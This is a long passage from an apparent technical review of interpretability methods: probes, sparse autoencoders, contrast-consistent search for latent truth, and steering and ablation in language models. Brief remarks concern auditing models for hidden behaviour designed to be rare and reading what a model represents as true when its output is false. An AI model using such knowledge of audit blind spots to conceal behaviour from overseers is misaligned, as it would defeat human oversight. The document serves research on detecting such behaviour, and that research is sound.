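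Single-trial comparisons show only correlation, so they cannot rule out that the recorded neurons hold a copy of information that the animal gets from other neurons. Panzeri and colleagues therefore also call for intervention, in which the experimenter imposes a pattern of activity on the neurons. This breaks the pattern's link with the rest of the brain. The experimenter then checks whether the animal responds as if it had perceived the stimulus that a decoder would read from that pattern.

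In a 2013 experiment by O'Connor and colleagues, mice used their whiskers to locate a pole. Both the rate and the precise timing of spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's choice. The researchers then used light to activate neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch. Changing the firing rate made mice respond as though a pole were there, but adding timing information did not improve the illusion. This suggests that the mice made little or no additional use of the timing, although an experimenter could decode the pole's position from it.

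The same kind of evidence favors MT, although classifiers decoded motion less accurately from MT than from V1. In monkeys, electrically stimulating MT biases the direction of motion that the animal reports.

An intervention can also mislead by exaggerating the importance of an artificial pattern that strongly affects behaviour but almost never occurs naturally. Panzeri and colleagues recommend weighting each result by how often the pattern arises during the task. A null result can be wrong too. In a texture task with rats, nearby neurons differed so much in their timing that activating them all at once would have destroyed any timing code under test.

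### What carries over to artificial networks

In *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms*, Vilarroya (2013) lists four assumptions behind reading representations from brain scans. Two are that the blood-oxygen signal tracks neural activity and that the pattern a classifier finds is neurally sound. Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid most of the measurement problems behind these two assumptions because they can record every unit exactly. They still have to make the other two assumptions, that the researcher's way of describing the stimulus matches the system's own and that the pattern is a representation.

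Recording every unit avoids the pooling that probably hid face identity from the scans, but researchers can reintroduce pooling by averaging activations over all the tokens in a text or by keeping only the top principal components. Individual units can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues found that in the network with an easy and a hard concept, even the units carrying information about the hard concept tended to respond more to the easy one. Someone who labelled each unit by its strongest response could miss the hard concept completely.

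The difference between a filter and a pattern applies fully to language models. "Noise" in Haufe and colleagues' analysis includes every process other than the one under study, which in a language model means all the other concepts that vary in the dataset. In the two-channel example, if s is sarcasm and d is the language of a review, a good sarcasm probe gives a large weight to a unit that responds only to language. "The sarcasm direction" could mean either the probe's weights, (1, −1), or the mean difference, which lies along (1, 0). These directions are 45 degrees apart and can have different effects when used for steering.

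The filter also changes with the dataset. If all the reviews are in English, the language unit is constant, and a penalised probe will give it no weight. The model and the pattern, (1, 0), are unchanged, but the probe's direction has moved by 45 degrees. This probe would be perfect on English reviews but could fail on Chinese ones, because it doesn't cancel the effect of language. Two probes for one concept can therefore point in different directions even if the model represents the concept in only one way.

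The case against the dictum also applies to linear probes. A linear probe resembles a network's next layer more closely than a decoder of brain scans resembles a neuron. But training sets that layer's weights to help the network perform its task, while a researcher fits the probe's weights to predict a label, so they may not read the same information. Even a probe that passes a control task may read information that the network doesn't use.

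Researchers can compare errors to test whether a system uses the information it carries, but this is in one way harder in artificial networks than in brains. A brain's activity varies even when the stimulus stays the same, so researchers can check whether the animal makes mistakes on the trials where its neurons carry the wrong information. A network normally computes the same activation every time it receives the same input, so researchers can only compare different inputs, and a confusing text may cause both the probe and the model to fail for separate reasons.

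Intervening is far easier in an artificial neural network than in a brain. Researchers can set any activation to any value, rerun the same input, and attribute the change in output to what they altered. They still need to check that the altered activations resemble ones the network produces by itself.

Even with full access to a network, researchers have to choose what to look for. A decoder for a brain or a language model needs labelled examples, so it can test for a concept only after a researcher has thought of it.

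## Recovery without labels: sparse autoencoders and other unsupervised searches

An unsupervised search takes a large set of activations and, without a list of concepts, finds directions that meet some general criterion. A person then works out what each direction represents. PCA is the simplest example, but it can't return more directions than an activation has numbers. Many researchers suspect that language models represent far more concepts than that by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for separating those directions.

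### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE assigns a value to each unit in a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from the few units whose values are not zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 units on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model whose activations contain 2,304 numbers. For an activation x, the encoder computes

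z = f(Wx + b)

Each row of W works like the weights of a linear probe, and each entry of z is the value of one unit. The sparsity rule f sets most of these values to 0. In a TopK SAE, f keeps only the k largest, for instance 64. In a ReLU SAE, f replaces negative values with 0, and training includes a penalty on the rest. The decoder multiplies each unit's value by that unit's direction d and adds up the results, along with a constant c:

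x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

This is the squared reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, which a basic TopK SAE omits.

This procedure doesn't refer to concepts, but researchers hope that the most efficient way to rebuild activations is to give each concept its own unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the units latents rather than features because researchers still have to establish whether the units match the model's features.

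### Scoring recovery

If researchers know a concept's direction, they can find the latent whose direction has the highest cosine with it. Korznikov and colleagues looked for cosines above 0.8. The cosine has to be compared with a baseline, because a large dictionary contains some near matches by chance. Among 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.35.

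In a real model, researchers have to use a probe's weights or the mean difference as the known direction. These were 45 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.71) in the two-channel example from neuroscience, so a latent that matched one perfectly would fail a cosine threshold of 0.8 when compared with the other.

Another score is the accuracy of the best single latent. Researchers pick the latent whose average value differs most between examples with and without the concept, then use it alone to classify new examples. They can also train a probe on a few latents, often five, so that an SAE can still score well if it divides a concept among several latents. For rare concepts, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the F1 score, which is high only if the latent activates on most examples of the concept and on little else.

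All these scores require labels or a known direction, so only the search is unsupervised. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for must recognise the right latent from the texts that activate it.

### Why training favours common, high-variance concepts

If no latent represents a concept, the concept's contribution to the activations stays in the reconstruction error. A yes-or-no concept that varies independently of everything else adds p(1 − p)d² to the error, the same quantity that determines how much variance it explains. In the product-review example with rare sarcasm, a latent for language would therefore reduce the error about 600 times as much as a latent for sarcasm.

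An SAE can also miss a faint concept because the concept's latent doesn't activate. A TopK SAE with k = 64 sets that latent to 0 if 64 others have larger values. In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty of weight λ, suppose the concept adds a vector of length c to the activation, in a direction perpendicular to all the others. The latent value that minimizes the loss is then c − λ/2, or 0 if c is less than λ/2. In the second case the latent should never activate, even if a linear probe could detect the concept perfectly.

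Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features chosen from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct level of sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these three, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each activation, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

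The features were all equally common, so frequency can't explain these failures. TopK's success also shows that the activations contained enough information to recover nearly all the features. The other designs must have reconstructed most of the variance from directions that didn't match the features.

The researchers then varied the features' frequencies from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, which is closer to real text. All four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

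Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar gap in ReLU SAEs trained on artificial data with 256 features. Across 200 training runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features. Even in the most successful setting, they recovered only 3.6% of them on average. Longer training didn't help in the setting tested. However, the share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features, so these SAEs were much less sparse than intended. The result may not apply to designs that directly limit the number of active latents.

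Other work is more encouraging. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover every feature under certain conditions, mainly that two features are almost never active at once. Language models are unlikely to meet that condition. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 0.95 for the rarest quarter of features on an artificial benchmark. The bias towards common features in current training methods is therefore strong but not inevitable.

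### Random dictionaries that score almost as well

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had some parameters fixed at random values. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights, so training could adjust the threshold at which each latent activates but not the pattern it responds to.

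The best single latent classified concepts with 70% accuracy in both a BatchTopK SAE and a version with random decoder directions. With random encoder weights, accuracy was still 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Among 73,728 latents, some latent will correlate with almost any concept, and researchers can use labels to find it. A single-latent accuracy of 70% is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

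The trained and random versions differed more clearly in reconstruction. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for random decoder directions and 60% for random encoder weights. A third baseline, which let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed above 0.8, reached 79%. Korznikov and colleagues treat this as evidence that near-random directions perform well, but the restriction leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction that meets it can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting one.

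### Massive activations

Reconstruction scores are less informative in models with massive activations, because these can dominate the variance. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. They help direct attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, towards those tokens. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied.

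In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs rebuilt 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. The variance outside the component is only about 0.1% of the total, so missing a third of it barely changes the usual score. If the SAE rebuilds the component almost perfectly and the component's share of the variance is w, the usual score understates the error on the rest by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), which was about 890 in this model.

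Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. An SAE can rebuild the dominant component with a single latent along its direction v, or with two latents along v + u and v − u, where u is any direction perpendicular to v, because the two copies of u cancel. The TopK loss is the same for both solutions, so SAEs that start from different random weights settle on different ones. Removing the latent along v − u leaves a stray copy of u in the activation, which can seriously disrupt the model. Ranking latents by the damage from removing them may then put such latents at the top, even though they don't correspond to any concept.

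In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Delisle and Tan fixed this by subtracting the dominant component from every activation before training the SAE, then adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

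The repair also reduced the error outside the component, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models. One reason is that the standard SAE had been using about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild the component at tokens with massive activations. The repaired Qwen SAE still missed more than a fifth of the variance outside the component. Across the whole dictionary, the share of latents with a match in another run stayed between 44% and 68%, and classifying texts from 20 latents was about as accurate as before. The repair therefore makes the ranking of latents much more trustworthy, but there is little sign that it makes a particular concept easier to find.

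### Splitting, absorption and chance

An SAE can capture a concept without having a separate latent for it. Plascencia uses animals and dogs to explain one reason, called absorption. Suppose "animal" and "dog" each add a vector of length 1 to the activation, in perpendicular directions. A text about a dog contains both, so two separate latents would have a total value of 2. One latent along the combined direction needs a value of only √2 (about 1.41), which lowers the sparsity penalty. In a TopK SAE, using one latent instead of two also leaves room for another. Training can therefore produce one latent for "dog, and so also animal" and another for "animal, except dogs".

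If 40% of the texts about animals are about dogs, the "animal, except dogs" latent will miss that 40%. A linear probe for "animal" reads the activation directly, so absorption doesn't affect it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that more training data didn't consistently reduce absorption.

A broad concept can also split into several latents. A small SAE may have one latent for "animal", while a larger one has latents for dogs, cats and birds but none for animals in general. Many researchers take splitting as a sign that an SAE's latents depend on its dictionary size and don't reveal any fixed set of features.

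Peng and colleagues disagree. They assume a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set. They prove that, under suitable conditions, SAEs with larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. A broad feature that splits in a medium-sized dictionary should therefore reappear in a large enough one.

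To test this, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert a text into a single list of numbers. In the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the SAEs recovered each level best at one of the two largest sizes, and some broad concepts did disappear and then return.

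This is good evidence that many latents are not accidents of dictionary size, at least in embedding models. If training recovers concepts in order of frequency, an auditor could find a rare one earlier by training the SAE on text where it is common. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that they shared only 26–59% of their latents.

The sparsity setting also affects what an SAE learns. A position paper on consistency between training runs, *Position* (2025), reports that an SAE with too few active latents merges or ignores some features. An SAE with too many can recover all of them but may add near-duplicates and becomes more sensitive to its random starting weights.

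SAEs that find concepts equally well may have few latents in common. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The best single latent was about as accurate after 5 million tokens as after 500 million. But only 2% of the latents closely matched those from the 500-million-token run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

### Latents and directions that change behaviour

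If latents correspond to the directions a model uses, they should resemble the directions researchers use to steer it. Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, by breaking each concept's steering directions down into SAE latents. The concept's own latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The directions with the largest effect on the model's behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the concepts' latents.

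Shukla takes this to mean that the steering directions failed to represent the concepts. The result could equally mean that the SAE had no accurate latent for many of the concepts, or that the latents' descriptions were wrong.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each latent and then predict which texts would activate it. Across 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was about 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was better for steering about 65% of the time. When they used only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation disappeared. A latent can therefore be easy to interpret without strongly affecting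 the output.

### The search for truth

Before SAEs became popular, researchers tried a narrower unsupervised search for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out which statements a model represents as true, even when its output is false and no human can supply the right answer.

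Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to give each statement a probability of being true, without any labels, by minimising

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

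The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also subtracted each "No" activation from its "Yes" partner and ran PCA on the differences. Classifying by the first component alone was 70.1% accurate, which they took as evidence that truth is a "salient" feature, meaning one that is relatively easy to find.

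That conclusion depends on how they prepared the data. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes as the most salient difference between the paired statements. Subtracting one statement's activations from those of its pair also cancels much of what the two share, such as the topic of the question. Finding that truth was prominent in what remained doesn't show that it is prominent in ordinary activations.

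Burns and colleagues recognised a problem with using variance to find truth: stretching a direction changes its variance, but later layers can undo the stretch. They therefore proposed "bimodal salience search", which looks for a direction along which the examples form two tight groups. For a direction θ, it minimises

(variance of the values below 0 + variance of the values above 0) / (variance of all the values)

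The value for each example is its position along θ. Stretching θ doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies the top and bottom by the same amount. A single bell curve centred on 0 gives a ratio of about 0.73. Two equal-sized groups whose averages are 6 standard deviations apart give 0.2, and 10 standard deviations give about 0.08. The ratio is therefore a label-free version of the margin Δ/σ, which distinguishes between probes that all have near-perfect accuracy.

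This search was 70.2% accurate, almost the same as PCA. Although it avoids the problem of scale, it has a similar bias against rare concepts. If only one example in a hundred belongs to the second group, the ratio is worse than for a single bell curve, even when the groups are 10 standard deviations apart.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. For any division of questions into two sets, a probe that outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" in one set, and the reverse in the other, has a loss of 0, because each question's two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could express every such division or that training would find it.

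To test what training finds in practice, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, then searched the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. PCA and many of the CCS runs separated the prompts by the added word, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. Both statements in a pair contained the same added word, so its effect should have cancelled if it had added the same vector to each. The word presumably changed how the model represented the difference between "positive" and "negative".

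In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. The unsupervised methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although they may have detected only whether the proposed answer repeated the word Alice used. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answer was still readable, and the searches missed it because something else was more prominent.

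Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. For PCA, "most prominent" means the direction of greatest variance in the paired differences. Without a definition like this, the claim would be circular, because "prominent" would mean only "what the search finds". CCS doesn't maximise variance, but its predictions were similar to PCA's, which suggests that variance explains much of its behaviour too.

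Researchers have since tried to repair the approach. Cluster-norm groups similar pairs of statements and subtracts the averages within each group, so that a distracting word no longer separates the pairs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on CCS and still treats the probe's output as the model's estimate of what is true. Farquhar and colleagues reject that interpretation.

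*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, PCA and newer methods. Some of the newer methods fed a model's own answers back to it as examples, and others trained probes on easy questions for use on hard ones. On a set of political statements, most methods did well with a prompt about political leaning and poorly with one about factual accuracy. Combining several predictors, or mixing unsupervised training with easy labelled questions, helped only sometimes.

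A search can also fail without a distraction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that looks for labels a model finds consistent and easy to predict from one another. The task was to choose the better of two poems, and the researchers had secretly decided that poems mentioning the sun were better. The method did no better than chance. The model could surely detect the word "sun", but nothing connected it to the quality of a poem. So a concept's prominence also depends on the question used to search for it.

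### What a missing latent shows

An SAE returns thousands of directions, so a more prominent concept doesn't necessarily hide a fainter one, as it can when a search returns only one direction. But a concept the model represents may have no latent of its own. It may be too rare in the SAE's training text or too faint to be among the active latents. Other latents may have absorbed it, or this training run may have missed it when another might have found it. A concept that doesn't fit on a line, such as the days of the week, will need several latents.

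The artificial data give a rough idea of how weak a missing latent is as evidence that a model doesn't represent a feature. When features varied in frequency, the best SAE design missed 57% of them. If an SAE misses 57% of the features a model represents and has no latents for features the model doesn't represent, a missing latent lowers the odds that the model represents a feature by a factor of only 1.75. For the designs that missed over 90%, the factor is about 1.1. When all features were equally common, TopK missed only 0.1%, which would make the factor 1,000. A missing latent is therefore stronger evidence of absence for a common concept than for a rare one, and hidden behaviour is often designed to be rare.

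Researchers who have labels can find out what went wrong by training one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. If only the first succeeds, the SAE has lost the concept. If both succeed but no single latent does, the concept is spread across several latents. If neither succeeds, the model may not represent the concept in a linear form at that layer.

An auditor without labels can't run this comparison. If this SAE has no latent for the concept, the auditor is unlikely to discover the concept by reading through the latents one by one, though a different dictionary trained on other text might reveal it.

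## Causal effect size: how much the output depends on the concept

Finding a latent for a concept doesn't show whether the concept affects what the model does. To test that, researchers change the concept's representation and measure how much the output changes. The result depends on how they change the representation and by how much, and on the input text.

### Three interventions

Let v be a direction of length 1 and h an activation, so that v · h is the activation's position along v. Ablation sets that position to zero:

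h′ = h − (v · h)v

Activation patching replaces it with the position of another input's activation, g:

h′ = h + (v · g − v · h)v

Steering adds a multiple α of the direction, whatever the current position is:

h′ = h + αv

To test how sarcasm affects a model's summary of a review, researchers could ablate the sarcasm direction v in a sarcastic review, patch in the position along v from a sincere version, or add v to a sincere review. Ablation can be hard to interpret because zero doesn't necessarily mean "not sarcastic". If sincere reviews lie at 3 along v and sarcastic ones at 5, ablation moves both to 0, a value that neither has. Patching instead uses a position that the model produced for the sincere version.

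### Three scales for the same effect

Researchers also have to decide how far to move the activation. They can move it as far as the concept normally does, by one unit of length, or as far as possible without exceeding a fixed limit on the side effect on unrelated text. They usually measure the side effect as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the model's predictions don't change and, for small moves, grows roughly with the square of the distance.

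Suppose a model decides whether to flag a review for a person to read, and three concepts affect the log-odds of flagging it. The numbers below are invented.

| Concept | Distance it moves the activation | KL from a one-unit push | Effect over natural range | Effect per unit | Effect at a KL of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 10 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sarcasm | 2 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
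| Refund | 3 | 0.0025 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Each scale ranks a different concept first. Language has the largest effect over its natural range because it moves the activation furthest, although each unit of movement has little effect. Sarcasm has the largest effect per unit. Refund has the largest effect for a fixed amount of side effect because pushing along its direction barely disturbs unrelated text, so researchers can push four times as far as they can along the sarcasm direction.

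The natural range is the right scale for measuring how much the model's ordinary behaviour depends on a concept. A fixed side effect suits someone who wants to control the model, but it requires choosing a dataset of unrelated text, and that choice can affect the result. For example, a direction that matters only in Chinese text will look harmless if all the unrelated text is in English. The effect per unit is the easiest to calculate, but it gives higher scores to concepts that normally move the activation only a little, such as the hard concept in the network Lampinen and colleagues studied.

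### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

The effect of a push also varies with the text, which Shafran and Geva explain by splitting the effect into three factors. They measure a concept's expression as the total probability the model gives to tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let p be the list of next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with 1 for each of the concept's tokens and 0 for every other token. The concept's expression is r · p.

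A network turns its final scores, called logits, into probabilities. A small push v changes the logits by about Jv, where the table J holds the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ × [(Jv)ᵢ − average of Jv]

The average weights each token by its probability. Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and Jv, again weighted by probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations (SD) and a correlation:

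change in expression ≈ SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the push affects the output. The second, responsiveness, is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. The third, alignment, is how closely the changes in the logits match the concept's tokens, and it can be negative.

Responsiveness equals √(m(1 − m)), where m is the total probability of the concept's tokens, and it is largest when m is one half. Suppose m is 0.2 and a push raises the logits of exactly the concept's tokens by 0.1. Capacity is 0.04, responsiveness is 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the formula predicts a rise in probability of 0.016. The exact rise is 0.0165. If m is only 0.001, the same push raises the probability by about 0.0001, or 160 times less. A difference between two concepts' effects can therefore reflect how likely their words already were in the test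 texts.

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They pushed the activations for 16,000 passages of web text along each concept's mean difference, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept less likely.

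These losses follow partly from arithmetic, since a product is small whenever one of its factors is small. But the experiment also shows that the approximation still works for pushes of a useful size, and that real contexts differ enough for each factor to matter.

When the factors were measured separately, capacity was concentrated in effectively 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, which is about 1% of the dimensions. The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. As long as the output stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5%.

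The effect also depends on the token's position. In one example, a prompt gives the colors of two boxes and then asks about the first, which is blue. Shafran and Geva pushed along the direction for "green" at different tokens and calculated the effect on the answer. Capacity was highest at the final token, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at the earlier word had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the final token.

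Linear probes often point along directions with little capacity. At equal length, a concept's mean difference had 26% more capacity than its probe. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes", confined to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity over many texts. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which takes much less computation. They are mainly useful as evidence that an ordinary probe gets a small part of its accuracy from directions the output hardly depends on.

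### The best probe is usually not the best push

The mean difference and the probe are two ends of a continuous range. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions along that range in three language models, using the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹m

Here m is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance matrix of activations with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w is a filter that cancels other sources of variation, as do the decoder weights that Haufe and colleagues analysed. As λ grows, w turns towards m.

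The researchers measured each direction's AUROC as a probe and its steering effect at a fixed KL divergence on neutral sentences. Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, which fell to 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference. Across ten depths, three models and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment), the best steering direction matched the best probing direction or lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

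How much the choice of direction mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. That gain shrank or vanished when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, so it came mostly from a difference between the datasets.

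It isn't obvious why the mean difference should steer better. In the two-channel example from neuroscience, suppose a later layer reads sarcasm as the best probe does, by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction would change the reading by 1.41, while a push of the same length along the mean difference would change it by 1. The result for truthfulness therefore suggests either that later layers don't read the concept along the probe's direction, or that pushing along that direction disturbs unrelated text more, so the push has to be shorter. We can't distinguish these explanations by comparing the two directions at a fixed side effect.

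Sadeghi and Becker also used linear maps to transfer directions from one model to another. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, while the transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of its steering effect. AUROC has a ceiling, which favors the probes in this comparison, but they still kept more in 9 of 12 cases on a scale without a ceiling. Two models may therefore be more similar in the directions that detect a concept than in the directions that change it.

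*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

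| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detecting concepts, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. SAE latents chosen by their descriptions were much worse than probes at detection but better at steering. Using labels to choose the latents instead greatly improved detection without improving steering.

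Part of the explanation may be that detection was too easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many concepts could be recognised from vocabulary alone. This may also be why the mean difference detected concepts as well as the probe here, even though it did much worse in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

The low SAE steering scores also depend on which latents researchers choose. Stanford NLP's leaderboard for the benchmark lists a later method that filters the latents before steering. That method scored 0.508 on the larger Gemma model, about three times the average for unfiltered latents at the same layers.

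In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a single truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether statements were true or false. Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers. To find the SAE latents responsible, they ablated sets of various sizes, including sets of 16 in one comparison.

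Ablating the 16 latents whose directions best matched the probe's flipped 6.1% of answers, compared with 17.6% for the 16 that contributed most to the probe's score and 0.8% for random latents. Direction matching probably did worse because a latent can point along the probe's direction but rarely activate, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Matching directions is like measuring an effect per unit of activation, while a latent's contribution also depends on how active it normally is.

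The set of latents that flipped the most answers also moved the probe's score the most. Tiwari and colleagues say that effects on the probe's score run opposite to effects on behaviour, but this is true of only some of their sets. The flips didn't make the model honest. In a test with a different set of latents, 86 of 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. The study covers one model and one layer, so the percentages may not apply to other models or layers.

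### Copies that survive an ablation

A model may use a concept even if ablating the concept's direction has no effect. *Refit the Probe* gives a simple example. Suppose an activation holds the same yes-or-no value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly, and so can the rest of the network. The ablation therefore measures how much the network relies on the first copy, not how much it relies on the value.

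The paper tested this in small networks trained to track a value through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In one network, a probe was 98.7% accurate before the ablation, and a newly trained probe was 98.8% accurate after it. Accuracy recovered with a new probe in nearly every case.

One can remove more of the concept by training a probe, deleting its direction, training another probe on what remains, and repeating until no linear probe beats chance. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one about reordering objects, deleting a single direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting all the directions found this way reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, so the networks depended heavily on representations that had looked unimportant when only one direction was deleted.

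This erasure was crude because it often deleted close to 100 of the 128 dimensions in these layers. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered performance by at most 3.9%, which rules out general damage as the explanation. But the deleted directions might also have carried other information that the task needed, so the result could overstate how much the networks depended on the concept.

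One training run gave a convincing null result. Erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on a yes-or-no value to 51.4%, close to guessing, but the network still solved the task perfectly. The network evidently didn't need a linearly readable copy of the value at that layer, although it might have had a nonlinear one or obtained the value by another route.

Readability and the effect of ablation can also peak at different layers. In a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned to report how deeply brackets are nested, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but ablating the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points on average. The network may already have turned the value into an answer by the last layers.

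The possibility of copies complicates a result from Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers to choose the right closing bracket, which requires finding the last bracket still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets from the activations, but ablating the probes' directions had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the last open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random bracket.

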